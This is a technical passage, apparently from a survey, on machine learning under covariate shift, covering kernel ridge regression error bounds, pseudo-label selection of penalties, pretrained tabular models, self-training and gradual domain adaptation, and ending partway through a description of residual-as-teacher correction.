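Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, work out this speed for kernel ridge regression when the density ratio never exceeds some number B. They prove that, with high probability, the target error is at most

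4λB‖f*‖² + 80σ²B (log n / n) Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB).

Here ‖f*‖² is the size of the true function as the penalty measures it, σ² is the noise level, and μⱼ describes how much the kernel's j-th feature varies over target inputs. The first term bounds the squared bias and the second bounds the variance.

For functions of one variable with a bounded average squared slope, the bound is smallest when the penalty λ is proportional to B^(−1/3) n^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. At B = 8, this penalty is half what it would be for the same sample without shift. The target error is then of order (B/n)^(2/3), and Ma and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Unweighted ridge regression on source data achieves this rate. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends this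 kind of result to other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification.

A setting that works well without shift can fail badly with it. An analyst could replace the penalty with a hard limit and pick the best-fitting function no larger than f*. Without shift, the error of this method falls at the best possible rate. Ma and colleagues construct shifts under which its worst-case error is at least of order B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), that error stays above a positive constant, while the error of tuned ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). In their simulations of these cases, the tuned ridge fits were much larger than f*, so the limit had excluded the functions that the analyst needed. The example requires a shift that worsens as n grows, so it isn't an error floor for a fixed pair of populations.

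Density ratios are often unbounded. If the target inputs are normal with variance 1 and the source inputs are normal with variance 0.9, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, although its mean square over source inputs is only about 1.006. When this mean square is finite, Ma and colleagues obtain the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a reweighted ridge regression that caps the weights and uses a penalty that shrinks with n.

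These results tell the analyst that a good penalty exists, but finding it takes knowledge of B, which is hard to estimate from samples.

### Why source validation picks the wrong penalty

The usual way to choose a penalty is to hold out some source examples and see which fitted model predicts them best. Wang's cosine problem shows how this goes wrong once a smaller penalty joins the two discussed earlier. The table gives the mean squared errors against f*:

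| Penalty | Error over source inputs | Error over target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

The medium penalty gives the lowest error on the source, but the small penalty does better on the target. About 208 of the 250 source examples fall in the left half of the interval, where the small penalty lets the curve follow the noise. Only about 42 fall in the right half, where most target inputs lie, and there the medium penalty flattens the curve too much. An analyst who validated on the source would probably choose the medium penalty and get about 40% more target error than with the small one.

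No penalty chosen without regard to the target avoids this problem entirely. Wang considers a source spread evenly over [0, 1] and compares two targets, one spread the same way and one concentrated at the point 1/2. Whatever penalty the analyst picks, there is a true function for which the error on at least one of these targets exceeds the achievable rate by a factor that grows as n^(1/15). Ignoring constants, this factor is only 2.5 at a million examples.

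### Selecting a penalty with pseudo-labels

Wang's algorithm uses pseudo-labels to choose among penalties:

1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit kernel ridge regression once for each penalty in a grid. The grid starts at a penalty of order 1/n and doubles until it reaches order 1, which takes about 15 candidates at n = 10,000.
3. On the second half, fit one more model, the imputation model, with a penalty of order 1/n. This is undersmoothing: the penalty is smaller than the one that would minimise prediction error, so the model has little bias but a lot of variance.
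4. Use the imputation model to predict a pseudo-label at each unlabelled target input.
5. Select the candidate whose predictions have the smallest mean squared difference from the pseudo-labels.

Every candidate here learns from real source labels, so the pseudo-labels never train a student. The imputation model would often be a poor choice for the final predictions because it fits the noise, but it can still rank the candidates well.

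Using pseudo-labels for selection doesn't remove the floor by itself. Suppose the imputation model has a fixed penalty of 0.1 in the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift. With unlimited source data, its coefficient is 0.714 instead of 1. The candidate with a penalty of 0.1 has the same coefficient, so the algorithm selects it and the target error is again 0.327. As n grows, the imputation model's penalty has to shrink and the grid of candidates has to extend to smaller penalties.

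### How much a source label is worth

Wang's effective sample size n_eff, which converts n source labels into an equivalent number of target labels, has an exact definition. Let Σ and Σ₀ be the second-moment matrices of the source and target inputs (or of their kernel features). Then n_eff is the largest number k, up to n, for which

kΣ₀ ⪯ nΣ + cI.

The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The constant c depends on the noise level and on bounds on the sizes of f* and the inputs.

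In the earlier example, 5% of source patients and 60% of target patients have a diagnosis, so 12,000 source labels include 600 diagnosed patients. A sample of 1,000 target patients would also include 600, so n_eff is about 1,000 if the diagnosis is the only input. With several inputs, the worst-covered direction determines n_eff, however well the source data cover the others. If no source patient has the diagnosis, n_eff stays at c/0.6 for any n.

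The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Wang considers linear regression with many inputs, where the variance of the j-th input falls as 1/j² in one population and as 1/j⁴ in the other. If the source is the 1/j² population, n_eff is of order n and the error bound is of order n^(−4/5). If the two populations swap roles, n_eff can be as small as order √n, and the bound weakens to order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.0006 and 0.046 at n = 10,000.

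The main theorem bounds the target error of the selected model, up to logarithmic factors, by

min over ρ of {R²ρ + (σ²/n_eff) Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ)} + cR²(1/n_eff + 1/n₀),

where R is an upper bound on the size of f* and n₀ is the number of target inputs. The part in braces is the usual error bound for kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ, fitted to n_eff labelled target examples, and minimising over ρ gives the bound for the best penalty. The rest is the cost of imperfect selection. For functions of one variable with a bounded average squared slope, the first part is of order n_eff^(−2/3). With n_eff = 1,000, that is 0.01, while the 1/n_eff in the selection cost is only 0.001.

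The bound goes to zero as long as n_eff and n₀ both grow, so the selected model avoids the floor that a fixed penalty causes. When the density ratio is at most B, n_eff is at least n/B, and the algorithm matches Ma and colleagues' rate without knowing B. It does so under the favourable assumptions that f* belongs to the kernel's function class, covariate shift holds exactly, and the analyst knows enough about the noise and the size of f* to set the ends of the grid.

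### Why bias matters more than variance in selection

Suppose f* equals 1 at every target input, and the analyst has to choose between a candidate that predicts 0.9 and one that predicts 0.7. If every pseudo-label is 0.75, the pseudo-labels have a squared error of 0.0625, and the analyst wrongly chooses the candidate that predicts 0.7 because it is closer to the pseudo-labels.

Now suppose the pseudo-labels have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Their mean squared error is 0.25, four times as large as before. But with 1,000 target inputs, the better candidate scores 0.08 lower on average, with a standard error of about 0.006, so the analyst almost certainly makes the right choice. The noise adds about the same amount to both scores and largely cancels in the comparison. More inputs do not cancel a consistent bias, because it favours the same candidate at every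 input.

Real pseudo-labels all come from one fitted model, so their errors are not independent. Wang's general result allows for this dependence. When an analyst selects among m candidates at n₀ target inputs, the expected extra squared error has one part proportional to the mean squared bias of the pseudo-labels and another proportional to V²(1 + log m)/n₀, where V measures the largest random variation of the vector of pseudo-labels in any one direction. If the errors are nearly unrelated across inputs, V does not grow with n₀, so the second part shrinks as n₀ grows. If the errors all rise and fall together, V² grows in proportion to n₀ and the second part does not shrink. An undersmoothed curve fluctuates over short distances, so its errors at distant inputs are less closely related.

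### How well selection works in simulations

Wang compared three ways of selecting from the same type of grid, at sample sizes from 2,000 to 32,000 with 100 runs each. One used pseudo-labels, one used held-out source labels (source validation), and an oracle used the true f* at the target inputs. The target errors lay close to straight lines on a log-log plot, falling as n^(−0.587) with pseudo-labels, n^(−0.565) with the oracle and n^(−0.478) with source validation. The exponents had standard errors of about 0.03, so pseudo-labels and the oracle did not differ significantly. The fitted lines imply that the sixteenfold increase in data reduced the error by a factor of about 5.1 with pseudo-labels and 3.8 with source validation.

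Weill and Wang (March 2026, revised November 2026) extended the method to logistic regression for yes/no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts, and the gap widened in their simulations. Their algorithm follows the same steps but replaces squared error with the model's log-loss, which for yes/no outcomes heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. The proof is harder because these estimators have no closed formula, but the rate in terms of n_eff is the same. They report excess risk, the expected log-loss on the target minus that of the true probabilities.

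Their simulated source puts 1/(B + 1) of its inputs in the right half of the interval, and the target puts B/(B + 1) there. They let B grow as a power of n, and these are some of the fitted exponents for n from 4,000 to 32,000:

| Growth of B | Pseudo-labels | Oracle | Source validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^0.40 | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.439 |
| n^0.50 | 0.386 | 0.369 | 0.285 |
| n^0.60 | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.111 |
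| n^0.65 | 0.301 | 0.176 | 0.008 |

Under the hardest shift, source validation hardly improved. At n = 32,000 its excess risk was 0.1361, compared with 0.0429 for pseudo-labels and 0.0265 for the oracle. Pseudo-labels had a steeper slope than the oracle, but their excess risk was still about 60% higher. The slopes come from only four sample sizes.

The curve for source validation is flat because the shift gets harder as n grows, although it looks like an error floor. About 18 source inputs fall in the right half of the interval at n = 4,000, and about 38 do at n = 32,000, so eight times as much data gives only about twice as many labels in the region that matters for the target. The bound of Ma and colleagues is for squared error, but it suggests why the curve is so flat. Without shift, the best penalty is of order n^(−2/3), and using it under shift gives a bound of order Bn^(−2/3). When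 B is n^0.65, this bound is n^(−0.017), which is almost constant. If B were fixed, the bound would go to zero as n grows, so source validation would be inefficient but have no floor.

Weill and Wang also varied the imputation model's penalty, with n = 16,000 and B growing as n^0.45. The selected model's excess risk was 0.012 with a penalty of 10⁻⁶, 0.011 with 10⁻⁵ and 0.020 with 10⁻⁴, but rose to 0.114 with 10⁻³. The penalty's value hardly matters as long as it is small enough. In practice, they use the smallest penalty in the candidate grid, which requires no target labels.

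### Results on real data

Weill and Wang's first real data set contains measurements of 900 raisins of two varieties. They assigned each raisin to source or target at random, with a probability that depended on one measurement. This created a covariate shift without changing the relationship between measurements and variety. Over 100 random splits, the mean target log-loss was 0.502 with source validation, 0.428 with pseudo-labels and 0.373 with the oracle. Two methods that reweighted source examples by estimated density ratios had losses of 0.478 and 0.469.

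Pseudo-labels closed a little over half of the gap between source validation and the oracle. The best penalty for the target was about 100 times larger than the best one for the source, the reverse of the pattern in Wang's simulation. A rule that always reduced the penalty under shift would have made the predictions worse.

The second experiment used Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals. Weill and Wang fine-tuned a large pretrained vision network on about 300,000 images from three hospitals, for use at a fourth, and used pseudo-labels to decide when to stop training. Stopping early limits how closely a network fits its training data, so the number of passes through the data serves the same purpose as the penalty. Over three runs, source validation selected the networks after 8, 18 and 21 passes, with a mean target log-loss of 2.09. Pseudo-labels selected them after 1, 2 and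 13 passes, with a mean of 0.82. The oracle's mean was 0.43.

Pseudo-labels beat source validation in every run, but the resulting log-loss of 0.82 was worse than the 0.69 from predicting a 50% chance of a tumour for every image. The networks may still have ranked images usefully despite their poor probabilities. Weill and Wang do not count this experiment as evidence for their theorem, because the networks are not kernel models and the covariate-shift assumption may not hold between these hospitals.

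### Teachers that cannot be retuned

Tuning assumes that the analyst can refit the model with different settings. A hospital that buys a risk score may receive only its predictions, and the model then stays fixed unless the vendor refits it. Even software that does refit may have a built-in penalty or size limit. A network may also have to stay small to run on a particular device, and then no choice of penalty will make it flexible enough.

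An analyst who holds the source labels can often avoid the problem by fitting and tuning a different teacher. The fixed teacher is a real constraint when the analyst can't reproduce its advantages, such as training on private records or with a great deal of computation.

An analyst can sometimes retune a closed program by rescaling its inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 before passing it to a ridge program has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 100, because coefficients a tenth as large then produce the same predictions. In the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift, this reduces the floor from 0.327 to about 0.00006. This doesn't work if the program standardises its inputs first.

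### Pretrained models for tables

A newer kind of fixed teacher is a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN. Its developers train a neural network once on simulated data sets, about 130 million of them for the second version, according to Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *TabPFN*. The analyst then gives the network labelled examples and unlabelled inputs, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its parameters. There is no penalty to tune, and new source data only lengthens the list of examples.

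*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains why the bias of such a model may persist. The variance goes to zero if the influence of each example shrinks fast enough as the number of examples grows, and Nagler proves that it does for a simplified, one-layer version of the network. For the bias to vanish over a rich class of possible truths, the prediction at x must eventually depend only on examples close to x. The network does not meet this condition because it combines examples through attention weights, which are larger for examples that resemble x but never zero for the others.

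Suppose 10% of the examples resemble x and each has 20 times the weight of any other example. Together they have 2/2.9, or 69%, of the total weight. The remaining 31% stays with dissimilar examples however long the list is. Later layers of the network may partly compensate, so the bias isn't necessarily large for any particular problem, but there is no general reason for it to go to zero.

Nagler tested this on the first version of TabPFN, a model trained on simulated data sets of up to 1,023 examples. In 500 simulated classification problems with five inputs, the variance fell as 1/n, while the squared bias fell until about n = 1,000 and then levelled off. There was no covariate shift, so the plateau has the same kind of cause as the floor of a fixed penalty. In *TabPFN Unleashed*, Liu and Ye (2025) also found that giving the model more examples reduced the variance while the bias levelled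 off. They used two real data sets, one about people's incomes and one from a bank's marketing campaign.

The analyst can reduce this bias without access to the network's parameters. Nagler does this by giving the network only the examples nearest to the input it has to predict. In the simulation, the number of neighbours grew as n^(4/9), which gives 60 neighbours for 10,000 examples. The bias kept falling beyond n = 1,000, though the variance was slightly higher. Choosing the number of neighbours is a form of tuning, like choosing the width of a smoothing window. Under covariate shift, this method will probably help least where source examples are rare, because the nearest ones may still be far away.

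Liu and Ye also reduced the bias by fine-tuning the whole network on the source data, but this increased the variance, especially with small training sets. Their own method leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains small additional networks that transform its inputs, then averages over several of them to limit the variance. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not provide.

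Such a model can still be a useful teacher at ordinary sample sizes, despite its persistent bias. Zhang and colleagues found that the second version of TabPFN, without any adjustment, sometimes beat methods designed for prediction under covariate shift. In a separate experiment without shift, they used it to fill in missing labels and then estimated regression coefficients from the completed data. With 300 or 500 real labels, the estimates had more bias than those of competing methods but generally a lower total error, because their variance was much smaller. With much more data, the smaller variance would matter less relative to the bias.

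Nagler studied the first version of TabPFN, as did Liu and Ye. The developers have since released several others, including TabPFN-3.5, and the bias of these models may level off later or at a lower value. An analyst who uses one as a teacher also needs to know when a shift has made it unreliable. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses this problem. Its 14 test data sets include hospital records split into emergency and planned admissions, two groups that differ in nearly every recorded variable.

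## Does another round of self-training remove the floor?

An analyst who can't retune the teacher might try self-training instead, with each student labelling the target inputs for the next student. With ridge regression, this usually raises the error floor. In classification, it can remove errors that no amount of source data would remove, but only if the positions of the target inputs carry information about their labels.

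### Repetition without true labels

This example uses the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift and a penalty of 0.1 for the teacher and every student. With unlimited source data, the teacher's coefficient is 0.714 instead of 1, and each student multiplies the coefficient it copies by t/(t + 0.1), or 0.976.

| Rounds after the teacher | Coefficient | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.327 |
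| 1 | 0.697 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.558 | 0.781 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 3.53 |

The coefficient approaches zero and the error approaches 4, which is what predicting zero for everyone would give. If the students had no penalty, the coefficient would stay at 0.714 in every round. Only the first fit uses the source labels, so nothing in later rounds can reveal that the coefficient is too small.

When a model has many coefficients, repeated self-training first erases those along the directions in which target inputs vary least. If the target second moment in a direction is 0.1, each round halves the coefficient, and less than 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds. If the second moment is 4, 78% remains after ten rounds.

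Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved a similar result for self-distillation, which retrains a model on its own predictions at the same inputs. In their version, the penalty changes each round so that the mean squared gap between the new fit and its training labels equals a set tolerance. Suppose there is one coefficient, the labels have a root mean square of 1, and the tolerance is 0.04. Each fit then falls short of its labels by 0.2, so the root mean square of the predictions shrinks to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over four rounds. The zero function then meets the tolerance, so the next fit is zero everywhere.

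Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve in this way to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The first rounds smoothed out noise, but later ones flattened the wave. They also trained image classifiers for more than ten rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose at first and then fell. The early gain came from reducing overfitting, which a larger labelled sample would also reduce, and more rounds don't correct the bias that remains.

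### Keeping the true labels in the mix

Repetition can do more if each student also sees the true source labels. In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study a student trained at the source inputs, with weight 1 − ξ on the true labels and ξ on the teacher's predictions, where ξ can be any number, including a negative one. They prove that the best mixture has a lower squared prediction error than the teacher, even on a different input distribution, unless the teacher's error is already flat as a function of its ridge penalty. The best ξ is negative when a smaller penalty would reduce the teacher's error.

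In the one-coefficient model with unlimited data, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions at the source inputs has a coefficient of 0.714², or 0.510. With ξ = −1.4, the mixed student has

2.4 × 0.714 − 1.4 × 0.510 = 1,

and the floor is gone. A negative weight adds a multiple of the teacher's source errors to the true labels, so it draws on the same information as residual correction.

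One weight can't correct every direction at once. A direction in which the teacher keeps half the coefficient needs ξ = −2, while one in which it keeps 90% needs about −1.1. The best compromise depends on the target error, which the analyst can't measure without target labels. Dang and colleagues estimate ξ from the training data alone, but their proof that this works covers only predictions on the training distribution.

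With true labels in every round, repetition can also greatly reduce variance. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) constructs regression problems with r independent input directions. Even the best-tuned ridge fit to these problems has an error of at least 0.98rσ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. After r rounds with a suitable weight for each round, the error is at most σ²/n. With 50 directions, the error falls by a factor of about 49. But both errors go to zero as n grows, so there was no floor to remove. The result also applies only to predictions at the training inputs, where there is no covariate shift.

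### Gaps between classes

Covariate shift alone doesn't link the positions of the target inputs to their labels, so any f* is compatible with any set of unlabelled inputs. Self-training needs a further assumption that does, and most such assumptions concern classification. The studies below therefore measure error as the share of inputs a model misclassifies. A classifier with zero error by this measure can still give poor probabilities.

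Suppose half of the target inputs are negative, spread evenly over [−3, −1], and the other half are positive, spread evenly over [1, 3]. A biased teacher puts its threshold at 1.4, so it mislabels a fifth of the positives. The student learns from the teacher's hard labels (+1 or −1). Its score at x is x − τ, where τ is its threshold, and it minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label × score). This loss is positive for any input on the wrong side of the threshold or within 1 of it.

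The best threshold for the student is 0.8, where the upward pull from the 10% of inputs with wrong labels exactly balances the downward pull from nearby inputs with correct positive labels. This threshold lies in the gap between the classes, so the student classifies every target input correctly, even though its teacher was wrong about 10% of them.

The gap makes this possible. If the target inputs were instead spread evenly over [−3, 3] and the true boundary were at 0, the student would keep the threshold at 1.4 and misclassify 23% of the inputs.

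The limit on how steeply the score can rise is just as important. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that without it, a student can copy the teacher and multiply all its scores by a large number. This reduces the loss on the pseudo-labels almost to zero without changing any predictions. A fixed limit on the weights therefore helps even with unlimited data, whereas in ridge regression a fixed penalty causes the floor. Kumar and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on its own soft labels need not change, because its current probabilities already minimise the loss.

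Expansion is a more general version of the assumption about gaps. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Wang and Long, 2021) takes it from earlier theory by Wei and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues. It requires that any sizeable part of a class, up to half of it, has many close neighbours in the rest of that class. If a classifier mislabels such a part, many inputs there must have correctly labelled neighbours. A classifier that gives nearby inputs the same label can't do this, so its errors can only be small and isolated.

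In the bound that Liu and colleagues prove, the target error of a source-trained classifier is at most

e + c + 2q + ρ/min(ε, q).

In this bound, e is the source error of a second classifier trained on target pseudo-labels, and c is the share of target inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Expansion applies to parts of a class larger than q, and ε sets how many neighbours those parts must have. The last term, ρ, is the share of inputs close to a point where the second classifier's prediction changes. With e = 0.02, c = q = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.15, and ρ accounts for 0.10 of that. The bound is therefore useful only if the second classifier's predictions are almost perfectly consistent among neighbours.

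Expansion fails if a class consists of two separate clusters and the source contains only one of them. A classifier can then mislabel the whole second cluster while still giving neighbouring points the same label.

### Features that lose their link to the label

Unlabelled target data can also show that a feature is irrelevant. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs made up of a signal and a spurious part. The signal determines the label in the target. The spurious part correlates with the label in the source, perhaps because of how the cases were selected, but is independent of both the signal and the label in the target. Covariate shift may not hold in this setting, because the spurious part can help predict the label in the source even when the signal is known.

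Their method starts from a source classifier and changes its weights in small steps to reduce the average of exp(−|score|) over the target inputs. This quantity is small when scores are far from zero, so the method favors confident predictions. They prove that the method takes the same steps as a form of self-training that relabels the inputs after every step.

In the target domain, the spurious part only adds noise to the score. If the signal alone gives a score of 3, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the expected loss from 0.050 to 0.081. If the signal gives a score of 0, the same noise lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.52. Training on confident examples therefore reduces the weight on the spurious part, while training on uncertain ones increases it.

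Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious part goes to zero if the source classifier is already fairly accurate on the target and the signal comes from well-separated, smooth clusters. They also show that self-training can increase this weight even when the classifier starts out accurate. If most examples have extremely large scores, their loss is so close to zero that they hardly affect the weights, and a few doubtful examples can then increase the weight on the spurious part.

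### Gradual shift

Sometimes the analyst has unlabelled data from populations between source and target, such as photographs from the intervening years. Gradual self-training adapts the model to each of these populations in turn. Kumar and colleagues give an example with two input coordinates in which this succeeds and direct self-training fails:

| Population | Positive inputs | Negative inputs |
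|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

The first coordinate gives the correct class in all three populations. In the source, the second coordinate works equally well, so more labels at the same two points can't show which one to use. If the source classifier uses the second coordinate, all its pseudo-labels on the target inputs are wrong, and a student trained on them learns to reverse the classes.

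In the intermediate population, the second coordinate still gives correct pseudo-labels, but its values of ±1/3 are too small to produce a confident score when the weight vector has length at most 1. To fit the pseudo-labels with a score of at least 1, the student has to rely mostly on the first coordinate. Every student that does so classifies the target correctly. The unlabelled intermediate data have therefore removed an error caused by inputs missing from the source.

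The general guarantee is much weaker when the source classifier makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues use a loss between 0 and 1 that counts each wrong prediction as 1 and each correct but unconfident one as a fraction. If the source loss is α₀ and each of T steps has m unlabelled inputs, the final loss is at most

β^(T+1) (α₀ + C/√m), with β = 2/(1 − ρR).

Here ρ is the farthest that any input moves in one step, R is the limit on the length of the weight vector, and C is independent of m. An input whose score is more than ρR on the correct side stays on that side after the shift. A classifier with a small loss has few inputs closer to its boundary than that, so most of its pseudo-labels in the next population are correct. The factor of 2 counts the wrong pseudo-labels twice because they can change which student fits best and can also make that student's loss higher on the true labels than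 on the pseudo-labels.

More unlabelled data reduces only the second term in the brackets. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is 0.39 after three steps and 0.98 after four when α₀ = 0.01 and ρR = 0.2 (so β = 2.5).

Errors can multiply in this way. In another example from the same paper, a few positive inputs start on the wrong side of the boundary. More positive inputs then move close to the boundary in one step, where their pseudo-labels are still correct, and cross it in the next. The wrong pseudo-labels keep the classifier from moving, and the error roughly doubles with each crossing. A source error of 1% grows to at least 16% after ten steps, even though one fixed classifier would be correct for every population along the way.

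Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, obtain a tighter bound, in which the source error is added once instead of multiplied. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the target error is at most

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√m + 1/√(mT),

where ε₀ is the source error and Δ is the average distance between successive populations. The two results don't conflict. In the doubling example, the share of inputs that move keeps growing, and so does the distance between successive populations. With unlimited unlabelled data, the bound of Wang and colleagues is still ε₀ + TΔ. Adding more steps can't reduce TΔ below the direct distance from source to target.

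Self-training can remove the initial error under a strong assumption about the shape of the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that gradual self-training reaches the best possible classifier if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds move slowly, the first classifier is close to the best one for the source, and unlabelled data are unlimited. The centres of the clouds determine the best boundary, and the classifier can find that boundary from the unlabelled inputs.

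### Filtering by confidence

Many methods use only the most confident pseudo-labels. This can slow the build-up of errors, but it discards inputs that the student may need. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) proves a bound with one term for the error among accepted pseudo-labels and another for the coverage lost by rejecting inputs. Accepting a fixed percentage in each round, such as the most confident 80%, controls coverage directly. Under the paper's conditions, both terms grow only logarithmically.

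Filtering works only if wrong pseudo-labels tend to have lower confidence. In the two-coordinate example, the source classifier gives both target inputs a score of the same size and both labels are wrong, so no confidence threshold can separate good labels from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues measured this problem on VisDA-2017, a benchmark of more than 200,000 synthetic and real images in 12 classes. The probability that a randomly chosen correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.89 when source and target had the same distribution, and 0.78 under shift.

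A more cautious approach keeps several possible labels for uncertain inputs. Hu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Label Enhancement Learning for Test-Time Adaptation*, rule out any class whose probability is more than a threshold τ below the highest. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, a τ of 0.3 keeps the first two classes, and a τ of 0.15 keeps only the first. They prove that this rule never discards the correct class if every probability is within τ/2 of its value under the best model for the target.

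The method lowers τ on a fixed schedule, on the expectation that the model improves as it adapts. If a persistent bias prevented this improvement, the method would discard correct classes while becoming more certain. The error bound of Hu and colleagues also includes the average distance between the pseudo-labels and the true class probabilities, which more target inputs don't reduce.

### Experiments with neural networks

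Kumar and colleagues compared direct and gradual self-training on three data sets. One was synthetic. Another consisted of handwritten digits, nearly upright in the source and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The third consisted of American yearbook portraits, which the model had to classify by gender. The source for the portraits was 2,000 images from 1905 to 1935, the target was 2,000 images from 1969 to 1973, and 14,000 unlabelled images came from the years between. The table gives the average target accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

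| Method | Synthetic data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Repeated self-training on the target alone hardly helped. Gradual self-training, which adapts the model through a series of intermediate sets, worked far better on the digits because each small rotation left most pseudo-labels correct. Its accuracy was only 33.5% when the intermediate sets instead mixed nearly upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones. The two methods also differed less on the portraits, where the real changes over time may have been less smooth.

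In a separate comparison on the digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 44.1% with soft labels and to 45.8% without regularisation. This agrees with the theory, although the theory is for linear classifiers.

On VisDA-2017, Liu and colleagues compared each class's share of the pseudo-labels with its true share during ordinary self-training. If 10% of images show buses but only 2% of the pseudo-labels are "bus", at least 8% of all images must have the wrong label. Over all classes, at least 26% of the pseudo-labels were wrong by this measure. This lower bound stayed almost constant throughout training, even as the total error rate fell, so more training didn't correct the imbalance between classes.

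Cycle self-training uses the source labels to check the pseudo-labels. It trains a second classifier on the target pseudo-labels, tests it on the labelled source data, and adjusts the two classifiers' shared features to improve the second one's performance there. This check is decisive in a constructed example where the label is x₁² − x₂², and x₁ and x₂ are each −1, 0 or 1. In the source, the remaining inputs, from x₃ on, equal x₂ up to sign, so x₁² − x₃² fits the labels just as well. In the target, they equal x₁ up to sign, so x₁² − x₃² is always 0, which is wrong for half of the target.

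No number of source labels can distinguish these formulas. If 100 of them fit the source equally well and only one is right for the target, ordinary self-training picks a wrong one 99% of the time. A wrong formula labels every target input 0, so a classifier trained on those labels misclassifies the 18% of source inputs whose label is not 0. Cycle self-training detects these errors and can reject the formula.

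Cycle self-training reached 79.9% accuracy on VisDA-2017, compared with 74.5% for FixMatch, a self-training method that filters by confidence. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, it averaged 73.0%, compared with 67.7% for FixMatch. In sentiment classification of product reviews, it reached 91.5%, compared with 89.2% for source training alone. These improvements are real, but they were measured at one sample size and don't show what would happen with more source labels.

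### Did these experiments vary the source labels?

A test for the error floor has to increase the number of labelled source examples while holding the unlabelled data and the fitting procedure fixed. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of unlabelled inputs per step, using two sets of altered digits, the portraits and a set of forest records. The target error first fell and then rose as they added steps, which supports their prediction that there is a best number of steps. But they kept the labelled source sample the same size, so their experiments did not test for the floor.

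*How Does Pseudo-Labeling Affect the Generalization Error of the Semi-Supervised Gibbs Algorithm?* (He, Aminian and colleagues, 2022) also varies the amount of unlabelled data, in a theoretical analysis without covariate shift. It examines the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the labelled training data. In mean estimation, the gap shrinks as unlabelled data grows, then levels off above the value it would have if every example had a true label. The pseudo-labels depend on the labelled sample, so they share its random errors, and adding more pseudo-labels doesn't average those errors out.

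Kumar and colleagues did increase the labelled source sample in one experiment, but the unlabelled data grew with it. They took N digit images, labelled them in their upright position, and used the same images without labels at each of 20 successive rotations of 3 degrees. The table gives the accuracy on the fully rotated images, in per cent:

| Method | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
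| Source labels only | 28.3 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Gradual self-training without regularisation | 55.7 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Gradual self-training with regularisation | 93.1 | 91.7 | 87.4 |

Ten times as much data did not improve either form of self-training. An error floor would produce this result, but the experiment can't establish that there is one. The model only had to recognise images it had already seen at other angles, which may be easier with 2,000 images than with 20,000. That could explain why accuracy fell in the last row, since a floor alone would only stop accuracy from rising.

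## How does repeated residual correction work, and what can it not correct?

Self-training can't detect a ridge teacher's shrinkage, because only the first fit uses the source labels. Residual-as-teacher (RaT), which Yamamoto and Wainwright propose as an alternative to soft matching, uses those labels in every round. The teacher predicts the student's errors instead of the labels, and the analyst subtracts the predicted errors from the student's predictions.

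### One round, step by step

The analyst starts with any student f⁰, such as one that predicts zero everywhere. Each round k = 0, 1, 2, … has four steps:

1. Compute the student's error on every labelled source example, eᵢ = fᵏ(xᵢ) − yᵢ. This takes the source inputs and labels.
2. Refit the teacher to the pairs (xᵢ, eᵢ), keeping its usual penalty, size or design, and call the result gᵏ. The analyst must be able to run the teacher's training procedure on new numerical labels, but needs no access to its internals.
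3. Evaluate gᵏ at the m target inputs. This takes only unlabelled target data.
4. Subtract a multiple η of the predicted errors from the student's current predictions at the target inputs, and fit a new student to the result. The analyst needs full control of the student here, but not of the teacher.

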